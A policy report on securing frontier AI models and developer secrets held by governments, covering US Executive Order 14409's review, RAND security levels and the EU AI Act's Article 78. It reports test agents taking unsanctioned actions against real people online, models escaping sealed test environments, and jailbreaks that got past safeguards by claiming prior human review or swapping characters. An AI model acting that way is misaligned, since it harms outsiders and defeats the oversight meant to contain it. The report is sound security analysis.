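# How governments should secure the AI models and sensitive AI information they receive

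## What governments receive from AI developers, and how receiving it can open new routes of attack

Governments increasingly receive unpublished accounts of accidents, safety test results and descriptions of security practices from AI developers, as well as the chance to try new models before the public can. These are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, built by a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In Britain, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests them by agreement with developers, and Executive Order 14409 provides for a review before release.

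*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sorts what governments were then asking of companies into four groups: notice before a large training run, information about physical and computer security, reports of large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs, and the results of safety tests. To check a company's test results, a government has to run its own tests, which require a fair amount of access to the models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers with shallow access produce more false negatives, meaning they miss dangerous capabilities that a model has.

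A government body that holds a secret is one more place from which an attacker could steal it. Each receiving agency (the government body to which a developer gives access or information) therefore enlarges the attack surface, the security term for all the points at which an attacker could try to get into a system or reach the material it protects. How much it does so depends partly on whether the agency has custody, meaning that it keeps a copy on its own systems. An agency does not have custody when its official only reads a document on the developer's screen, or its tester only sends questions to a model running on the developer's computers.

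### What developers hand over

The material governments receive ranges roughly from harmless documents to the model itself. Summaries written in the style of a public report would give a thief little beyond early notice. Incident reports are more useful to a thief because they describe how a model or a company's controls failed, and the description could be used to repeat the failure until the company fixes the fault. Evaluation results show what a model can do and sometimes which prompts got it to do so. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers who can retrain a model and examine its classifiers (the filters that screen inputs and outputs) learn ways around those filters, which would help an adversary if they leaked.

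A description of a developer's defences is even more dangerous, because an intruder can use it to learn where to go and what to avoid. It can also fit in an email attachment, whereas a frontier model takes up terabytes, so its theft has some chance of showing up as a very large transfer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the research organisation RAND, similarly found that some of the design know-how behind better models can pass to an outsider in a brief conversation or through a glimpse of a screen. Ranking material by the harm its theft would cause therefore does not rank it by how hard it is to steal, and the documents in the middle of the range may well be the most likely to be stolen.

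Governments can also receive details of unpatched software flaws that a model has found. Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview so good at finding and exploiting serious flaws that it limited access to selected defenders (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026, *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*). Anyone who obtains a list of such flaws before the software's makers have fixed them can use it to attack the software's users, who had no say in whether the list was shared.

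Anyone with remote access to a model can use it, and testers often get access to a reduced-safeguard version, which is a copy with some of its refusals and filters removed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company reduces safeguards for outside testers of its models' hacking skills so that they can measure those skills accurately. A thief who gained access to the same version would have a hacking assistant that rarely refuses, and there is demand for one. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026 describes suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and politically motivated individuals using its Claude models in cyber operations over the previous six months.

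Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, matter most. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) notes that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. Somebody who copies the finished weights avoids that cost and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computing power to run it, which RAND then put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* puts the cost of more recent training runs near $1 billion, so a thief would now save more. The loss is also permanent, because the developer cannot recall copied weights, and it cannot see what the thief does with them.

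### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

"Model access" means any arrangement that lets an outsider query, inspect or run a model. Charnock and colleagues divide it into three levels of depth.

With black-box access, a tester sends the model questions and reads its answers, and sometimes its written-out reasoning, but does not receive the weights. Another developer that collects enough of these answers can still train its own model to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) warned in September 2026 that China-based AI companies were doing this to American frontier models. Someone who stole a tester's account could do the same to a model that is not yet on sale.

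Grey-box access adds a limited view of a model's internals. One common form is log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next token. These scores can reveal part of the developer's private design. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and others, who used them to work out a model's hidden dimension, which is the length of an internal list of numbers. The model calculates tens of thousands of scores from this much shorter list, so the scores can vary only in as many independent ways as the list has entries. An attacker who collects enough sets of scores can count those independent ways to find the list's length.

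White-box access gives testers full access to a model, so they can read its internal activity, compute how its outputs respond to changes in the weights, and train it further. The risks include tampering and theft of the weights. Testers can have white-box access without custody of the model. A developer can let them perform many of these operations through a controlled interface that never releases the weights, or use a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read.

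Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for models that represent a sharp jump in capability, or whose release depends on the test, but these are also the models most worth stealing.

### Routes of attack that sharing adds

RAND's 2024 study catalogued 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine categories. The study is intended for developers and does not cover government measures, but several of the methods apply directly to an agency that receives sensitive material. These exploit additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, exposed credentials, vendors with access to information, and software that nobody has updated.

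Someone can intercept a file during transfer, or an employee can send it to the wrong address. RAND treats encryption in transit as a basic measure for model weights, and it makes equal sense for a security plan. Copies tend to accumulate once the file arrives. A report sent to six officials sits in six mailboxes, in the backups of those mailboxes, and perhaps on a shared drive whose permissions someone set years earlier for another purpose. An intruder who broke into the agency looking for something else may come across a copy.

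Remote access avoids most of these copies, but it depends on credentials, typically an API key (a string of characters that lets a program use a model over the internet). The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms working for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key and used models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview running without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026, not from its own monitoring, and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data. A government agency that issues keys to its own testers runs the same risk.

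People with legitimate access can also steal material. The experts whom RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and an agency adds its own insiders, including testers, system administrators and the staff of whichever contractor runs its computers. If the agency passes material to another agency, a contractor or a foreign government, the same risks arise there, and the developer may not know the material has been shared. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work with several companies could unintentionally transfer know-how from one to another.

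An attacker who breaches a government agency can use its connection to a developer to attack the developer. Suppose a developer opens a link through its outer defences so that government testers can reach an unreleased model. An intruder who takes over a tester's laptop can use that link too, and if the developer has not isolated it from its other systems, the intruder can reach those as well. This risk exists almost regardless of what the agency itself stores.

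The newest route of attack is the model being tested. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that agencies and their contractors should treat AI models on their networks as insider risks, since the models have authorised access and could use it for sabotage or blackmail. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking skills. Agents had been acting against real people and organisations. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute's finding that 10 of 122 runs of a single challenge (about 8%) involved unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took the other two.

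The conditions of the test explain part of this. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reported that the institute had switched off some safeguards, deliberately given the agents internet access, and not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. But models have also reached outside systems in tests that were meant to be closed off from the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator had left a test environment connected to the internet by mistake. It also cites OpenAI's disclosure that models had used an unknown flaw to break out of a sealed environment. The agents at UK AISI targeted outsiders, and the published counts cover those outsiders, not any developer's secrets. Still, an agent that can send data out of an agency's network could in principle send the agency's files. It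 could also take any API key it can reach, which is one reason Anthropic now asks testers to keep keys outside the test environment.

### Legal secrecy and technical security

Developers who raise these concerns are usually promised confidentiality, a term that covers two largely unrelated protections.

Legal secrecy limits what an agency and its staff may disclose. In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal such information without authority. Non-disclosure agreements impose similar limits by contract. Technical security limits what an intruder can reach, through encryption, login rules, separated networks and logs of who opened what. Charnock and colleagues list legal, technical and physical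 safeguards separately, and the physical ones include escorted visits and on-site reading rooms.

Legal secrecy does not stop hackers. A foreign intelligence service can steal a document without filing a records request, and a document exempt from disclosure can sit on the same server, behind the same password, as an agency's least sensitive files. The law does stop competitors from obtaining a rival's secrets by requesting them, and the threat of prosecution may deter employees from leaking. Encryption cannot replace these legal protections, because an agency that holds the key can decrypt a file and publish it. Developers need both legal and technical protection, and a statute that only exempts their documents from disclosure does not protect them from theft.

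### Impact levels and security levels

Two scales help in asking how strong the technical side should be. US federal agencies use FIPS 199, a standard that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2004. An agency considers what would follow if outsiders read the information in a system, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. It rates the harm low if the effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. That rating is the system's impact level, and it determines how demanding a set of standard controls the agency must apply. (The US military's numbered impact levels, such as IL6, belong to a separate scheme.)

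RAND's scale has five security levels for protecting model weights, each defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept on servers only, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
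| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Very few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Purpose-built facilities and hardware that take years to plan |

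FIPS 199 rates how much harm a breach would do, while RAND's levels rate how capable an attacker a system could withstand. One rating can't be converted into the other, and a "high" rating under FIPS 199 does not mean that a system would withstand an attack by a hostile state. RAND designed its levels for companies, and *AI Integrity* (2026), which proposes that NIST and CAISI turn SL3 to SL5 into voluntary standards, is also aimed at developers. The levels still apply fairly well to agencies, because one of the settings RAND considered is a separate organisation running a model on its own premises, which is the position of an agency with custody of weights.

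In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company met SL3. In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter, and this anonymous sourcing is a reason for some caution. More generally, outsiders cannot say exactly which level each company has reached, according to AI Frontiers.

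Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' practices, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Mehta also reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its measures would not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic's published security standard, as quoted by the newsletter ailabwatch, does not claim to protect against state programmes that target the company specifically. It seems that neither company can count on stopping a determined state.

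### The arithmetic of extra copies

A short calculation shows when one more copy at an agency makes little difference, given how exposed developers already are. The percentages were chosen to make the sums easy and are not estimates for any real organisation.

Suppose that *n* organisations each hold a copy of the same weights, and that each has a chance *p* of losing its copy to a thief in a given year, independently of the others. One holder keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − *p*. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that at least one thief succeeds is whatever remains:

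total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 2%, the risk is 2% with one holder and 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%, with five, even though each holder is as careful as before.

Holders are rarely equally secure, and the least secure ones account for most of the total risk. If a developer has a yearly risk of 2% and an agency with a risk of 10% is added, the total is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or 11.8%, nearly six times the original risk. If the developer's risk is 30% and the agency's is 2%, the total rises only from 30% to 31.4%. For weights, the objection therefore has some force when the developer is much less secure than the agency. It has less force for documents, because an agency may hold the security plans and incident reports of several rival companies, and a single theft may expose them all.

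Risk depends on how long each holder keeps a copy, as well as on the number of holders. If a holder's risk is 2% a year and spreads evenly over the year, keeping a copy for 30 days carries a risk of 1 − 0.98^(30/365), or about 0.17%. Prompt deletion is therefore mostly an easy way to reduce risk, provided the agency also deletes the backups. It does not help against an intruder who is already inside the agency's systems when the file arrives and can copy it within hours. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

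The formula also assumes that the holders fail independently. If they share a supplier, such as a cloud company or a file-transfer product, a single break-in there can expose them all. Suppose each of the five holders still faces a 2% risk, but one percentage point of it comes from a shared supplier whose breach would expose everybody. The chance of at least one theft falls from 9.6% to about 5.9%, because some thefts that would have happened separately now happen together. The chance of all five losing their data together rises from about three in a billion to about 1%. If the five hold identical weights, the first theft does the damage, so the chance of at least one theft is what matters, and sharing a supplier lowers it. But if they are agencies that each hold different companies' secrets, the shared supplier creates a 1% chance each year of losing all those secrets together, which was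 practically impossible before.

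## The US pre-release review of frontier models under Executive Order 14409

The US government began requiring sensitive information from frontier AI developers in 2023. Under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed that October, companies training the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training runs, model-weight security and safety test results. As the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, the administration relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry. In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly and asked the public how it should collect and store such sensitive information. It never issued a final rule. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research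 Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Meanwhile, developers were sharing models by agreement. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their major new models with CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that both companies had updated their agreements and that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them. According to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, and developers had sometimes given it versions with reduced safeguards.

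In earlier work with Anthropic, the centre found that a user could get past the model's safety mechanisms by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic fixed both weaknesses, but until then a thief could have used the findings to misuse the model.

SecureWorld also notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and that the White House pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days. A later administration could therefore move or merge the centre fairly easily, along with any information it holds. Some of this may already be happening. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) used a new name for the centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press's sources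 worried about the centre's independence. The change also raises the question of whether developers' test results now go to that office.

### The steps in section 3

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a review of new models, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

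The review starts with a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can hack. A model counts as a "covered frontier model" if it scores above a threshold, which is also classified. The director of the NSA decides which models pass that threshold after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building a model, but Wilson Sonsini observes that the order sets no deadline for an answer and provides for sharing the assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

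If the model is covered, the developer may give the federal government access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days. The developer and the government choose the partners together. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that press reports of a 30-day review before *public* release are therefore wrong. A model could go to the government, then to selected partners for an unspecified time, and only later to the public, if at all.

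All of this is voluntary on paper. Section 3(c) rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence or permit.

### What "appropriate" protection leaves open

One phrase in section 3 deals with the security of what the government receives. It makes access to a covered model conditional on "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", along with limits on how officials may use and disclose what they receive. The list of topics is quite good, since it covers legal secrecy, technical security, and the risk of theft by the agency's own staff.

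But the phrase contains no requirement that anyone could check. It names no impact level under FIPS 199 and no counterpart to RAND's security levels, so "appropriate" could mean protection against amateurs or against a hostile state. The order also doesn't define "access". Wilson Sonsini describes the review as giving the federal government a pre-release copy of the model. The wording would fit equally well if government testers queried a model that stayed on the developer's computers, which would be much safer.

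The order also identifies the recipient only vaguely, as "the Federal Government", so no single agency is plainly responsible for keeping the material safe. The security condition applies only to the access period. It does not apply to the selection of trusted partners, or to the earlier step in which a developer describes an unfinished model to find out whether the order covers it. That description may include the model's architecture and early test scores, which would be useful to a competitor.

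A developer that thinks the government has broken its promise cannot sue under the order, because section 5(c) creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its employees. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders, and it does not cancel rights under other laws or a signed agreement. But a developer cannot rely on the word "appropriate" by itself. Section 5(b) also makes the order subject to available funds, and the Congressional Research Service notes that it depends on existing appropriations. Secure facilities are expensive, so this condition is a practical limit as well as a legal one.

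The same research service, which advises Congress, warns that gathering sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The agencies were supposed to write a framework that filled these gaps. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported on 3 August that they had met their deadline, and that the framework was meant to detail the confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk rules. The White House did not publish it. The next day, officials went through the text with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia.

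Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on that meeting, who spoke anonymously to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* of 4 August, the framework provides for high-security storage of the models, detailed logs of who uses them, and limits on employees' access during the 30 days. Officials from several offices would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.

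Each measure helps against some routes of attack, with gaps that the brief descriptions do not fill.

Limiting the number of people with access is probably the most useful. Suppose that 200 officials can open a model, and that each has a 0.1% chance in a given year of stealing it or of losing their login to someone who does. The chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. With 20 officials it falls to about 2%. (These figures are invented to show the effect, and assume that the events are independent.)

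It is unclear whose employees the framework limits. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interpreted the limit as applying to the developer's own staff, who would have to stop or reduce their use of the model while the government examined it. That would address the risks of companies using powerful models internally before outsiders have tested them, but not the risk from insiders at an agency.

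If the government has the weights, high-security storage makes them harder for an outside intruder to reach. But testing a model requires loading it onto powerful computers and giving testers a way to reach it, and both the connection and the testers' machines then need protection. "High-security" could describe a locked room with no network or a well-run commercial cloud, and the difference matters a great deal when the model itself may attack. In July 2026, test agents that UK AISI had deliberately given internet access began acting against outsiders, and storage rules would not have stopped them. Nobody has said publicly whether the American environment blocks outgoing connections.

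Logs help investigators work out who took something, and they may deter an employee who expects to be caught. They can stop a theft in progress only if a person or program reads them quickly enough to intervene. Anthropic learned only from an outside tip that contractors were misusing one of its keys. The people whose actions are logged should also be unable to alter or delete the logs, since an administrator who can copy a model may also be able to erase the evidence. It is unclear from the published accounts whether a developer can see the logs for its own model, which would give it an independent chance to notice a problem.

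Review by several offices adds to the risk of theft. Section 3 names six bodies that could plausibly take part, each with its own staff, networks and contractors. The added risk is modest if they all log in to one controlled environment, but if each office gets its own copy of the test results, a thief can target the least secure office. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some officials thought the order was giving a new group work that CAISI already did, while CAISI was expected to continue its own evaluations. A developer could end up sharing the same model with both the new group and CAISI, which would add to the risk.

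The preference for near-final models should reduce how much the government receives, since a company would hand over one version instead of a series of unfinished ones. It also shortens the period in which stolen access is worth more than an ordinary subscription. Stolen weights, however, stay valuable after release because a closed model's weights remain secret, and a near-final copy is the most valuable one to steal. Reviewing models this late also has a safety drawback, because the developer has little time to fix a serious problem that officials find a few weeks before launch.

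Excluding open models makes sense for custody, because their developers intend to give the weights away. But Nolan notes a drawback: the review then misses the open Chinese models that most worry US officials.

The reported measures all protect models, and none clearly covers documents. Yet the Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of attack tests. Their answers could easily be kept in an ordinary email inbox, even if the model itself is well secured.

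### What developers still cannot know

A developer deciding whether to take part would want to know who certifies that the environment is secure. Under ordinary federal practice, a senior official of the agency that runs a system authorises its use. Unless the framework provides otherwise, the receiving agency would approve its own security, and the developer would have to rely on that agency's judgement.

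Just Security notes that the order does not say what happens after 30 days. The government's access could end, or the two sides could agree to extend it. Even if access ends, the published accounts mention no duty to delete the model, the backups or the testers' notes. Without such a duty, the 30-day limit may do little to reduce the risk of theft.

No published account of the framework describes a duty for agencies to tell a developer when they have lost its material. A developer that hears of a theft within hours can cancel keys, warn users and fix the weaknesses described in stolen reports, but it can do much less if it hears months later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 9 September that the framework also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly. The government has not published the terms on which companies take part, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has agreed to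 compensate anyone for a breach.

Even the companies that have seen the rules may struggle to answer these questions. They received a draft and sent back changes, but at the August meeting officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text. Axios's sources said that companies were essentially relying on memory, and that it was still unclear who reviews the models or has access to them. Without a copy of the rules, a developer's security team would find it hard to check whether an agency follows them.

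Without enforceable rules, a developer's best protection is its freedom to withhold a model, or offer only remote access, if the government's security looks weak. Events in June 2026 put that freedom in doubt. On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, and the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that month to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

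The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps made the framework voluntary in name only, because every developer had now seen what could happen to a company that fell out with the administration. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion. The White House disagrees, and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* quotes an official telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part is voluntary. These positions can both be true if the order is voluntary as written but not in practice. A company with doubts about the security of an agency's systems may therefore hand over its model anyway.

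### The dispute over secrecy

The White House has given little explanation for withholding the framework. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios in August that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In September another official said only that the White House was still working with industry to implement the framework.

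There is still a reasonable case for some secrecy. If developers or foreign states knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. A map of the storage environment would help an intruder, as a developer's security plan would. Semafor's more mundane explanation is that the government has not yet decided enough to have much to hide. If that is right, publication would mainly show what the government has yet to work out, and agencies are receiving models before they have settled how to protect them.

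These arguments do not apply to the whole document. Without giving a thief useful information, the government could publish which security standard applies, who certifies the environment and when officials must delete a model. NIST publishes its security controls in full, even though hostile states can read them.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, called the secrecy around the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal journal Lawfare, asks which models are covered, who has seen the framework and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. His larger complaint, writing for the Center for American Progress, is that hidden rules invite favouritism. An administration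 could give one political party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the other without outsiders knowing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on errors in the government's assessments. The NSA director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities, work under defence contracts, and do not depend on money from AI developers. However, they would be additional holders of sensitive material unless their staff worked inside the government's environment.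 The proposal is also meant to check the soundness of the tests, and would not by itself show developers whether the government's building and network are secure.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked four agencies for the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued them on 1 September. Its request explicitly excluded the classified benchmark and threshold. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that officials had already shown the framework to selected companies, which makes it harder to treat as too sensitive to release. It also draws a comparison with OpenAI, which published a 37-page report within about six weeks of its models' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Independent testers used that incident to study how agents escape, but they cannot tell whether the government's review covers the same behaviour.

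As of the start of November 2026, the lawsuit had revealed little information. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described a first release of 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

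### Testing before the British do

The secrecy also limits what other governments can see. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) bases its account on reports by Politico and Bloomberg, which a British official confirmed. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

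Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute, and said the model was available only to a set of US organisations while it worked with the government to widen access.

The companies would have given the models to Britain themselves, so this is not onward sharing, in which an agency passes on material it has received. The effect on the attack surface is similar, though, because the US government is influencing how many other governments hold sensitive access and when. While the American review lasts, attackers have one government to break into instead of two. That benefit is temporary if Britain gets the model a month later, and it requires delaying an experienced second team of testers, who might find something the Americans missed. UK AISI's trouble with its own test agents that summer would have been a more direct security reason for caution, but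 Stan does not report it as one of the reasons.

The more difficult case is when the US government itself does the sharing. American officials might want to send a model's test results to British colleagues, or ask them to repeat an experiment on a version with reduced safeguards. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the framework. No published rule establishes whether the British government may receive the results, whether anyone must first ask the developer's permission, or which country's security standards would then apply.

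## The EU AI Act's duties on the authorities that collect information

The European Union's published law covers several matters that the American framework keeps from public view. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the European Commission (the EU's executive branch) powers over developers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission exercises these powers through its AI Office. Article 78 sets out the duties of the Commission and other authorities toward the companies whose secrets they collect.

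### Article 78, clause by clause

Article 78 of the AI Act (full text at artificialintelligenceact.eu) imposes a duty of confidentiality that has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could compel developers to cooperate. Its first paragraph binds the Commission, the national authorities that police AI products, the "notified bodies" that certify high-risk systems, and any other person or company "involved in the application of this Regulation". Contractors and outside testers therefore have the same duty as officials. The duty covers trade secrets and source code, except where EU trade-secrets law permits disclosure, such as for whistleblowing.

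The second paragraph covers technical security as well as legal secrecy. It first limits authorities to requesting data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. This limit also improves security, because attackers can't steal data from an agency that never collected it. A critic writing for the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) objects that the Act never defines "strictly necessary" and that the standard sets too high a bar for regulators. However, the critic applies the phrase to disclosure, while the Act uses it to limit requests. Under either reading, the authority first decides what it needs, and a developer that disagrees must contest the request under threat of a fine.

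Authorities must also have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures". This is somewhat stronger than the American order's "appropriate", because "effective" implies that the measures have to work. But like the order, the article doesn't name a security standard or the type of attacker the measures should stop.

Finally, authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The Act sets no fixed deadline, and the purpose can last for years. Article 10 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed procedures for enforcing the Act against model developers, gives the European Commission five years from an offence to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and any time spent in court is added to the limit. An official could reasonably argue that evidence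 remains necessary throughout. If the risk of theft were 2% a year, to take a hypothetical figure, a file kept for ten years would have about an 18% chance of being stolen, compared with 0.17% for one kept for 30 days.

The article's rules on onward sharing offer limited protection. Under paragraph 3, an authority that receives confidential information from a national authority must consult that authority before disclosing it. This applies only when police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use certain high-risk systems and disclosure would endanger public and national security. The national authority's consent is not required, and the developer has no part in the consultation. Paragraph 4 leaves the authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings. Paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, where necessary,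 if the two sides have an arrangement "guaranteeing an adequate level of confidentiality". It does not mention the foreign regulator's cybersecurity, and nothing in the article requires anyone to tell the developer that its documents have been sent abroad.

The strictest rule in Article 78 protects law-enforcement, immigration and asylum authorities. When one of them develops its own high-risk system for biometrics, policing or border control, the technical documentation stays on its premises. The regulator can see it immediately on request, but only through staff with the right level of security clearance. The regulator may also "obtain a copy", which partly defeats the purpose of keeping the documentation on site. The EU legislators evidently knew how to write a rule against unnecessary custody, similar to the on-premises source code reviews that some software companies offer governments,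 but they did not extend it to developers of frontier models.

The article also does not require authorities to tell a company when they have lost its secrets. A developer does have one advantage over its American counterpart, because the EU treaties make the Union liable for damage that its institutions cause. The developer could sue in the EU's courts, but it would have to prove that there was a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it and that the breach caused its loss. Both would be difficult to prove, because the wording is as general as "adequate and effective" and stolen information may turn up years later in a rival's product.

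### How frontier models come under these rules

Much of the AI Act concerns products such as hiring software and medical devices. Four articles extend it to general-purpose models, which include frontier models.

Article 53 requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model to keep technical documentation and hand it over on request. The documentation describes the model's architecture, its number of parameters, how it was trained and how much computing power that took. Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without waiting for a request. Both articles make whatever the authorities obtain, including trade secrets, subject to Article 78.

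Articles 91 and 92 are the means of enforcement. Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this power the foundation of the system, because the AI Office cannot judge compliance without knowing what a model can do and how its developer trained it. Incomplete or misleading answers can lead to a fine.

Under *Article 92*, the European Commission can test a model itself when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can request access through programming interfaces (APIs) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Before requesting access, the AI Office may, but need not, hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards, which could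 settle the matter without access to the model.

Developers also give the AI Office a good deal of information under a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. They can sign it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Signatories submit their safety and security framework, then a report on each new high-risk model, covering its dangers and the measures protecting it. The AI Office gets the full version, while the public may get a summary with the sensitive parts removed. If thieves take a model's weights, the developer has five days to report it. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, most of the relevant developers have signed, and the AI Office received information and held technical talks with them during the year before its powers began.

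The Code therefore concentrates descriptions of several rival companies' defences in the AI Office. Each signatory is also asked to state which kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop. The AI Office has not said publicly which kinds of attacker its own security for this information is meant to stop.

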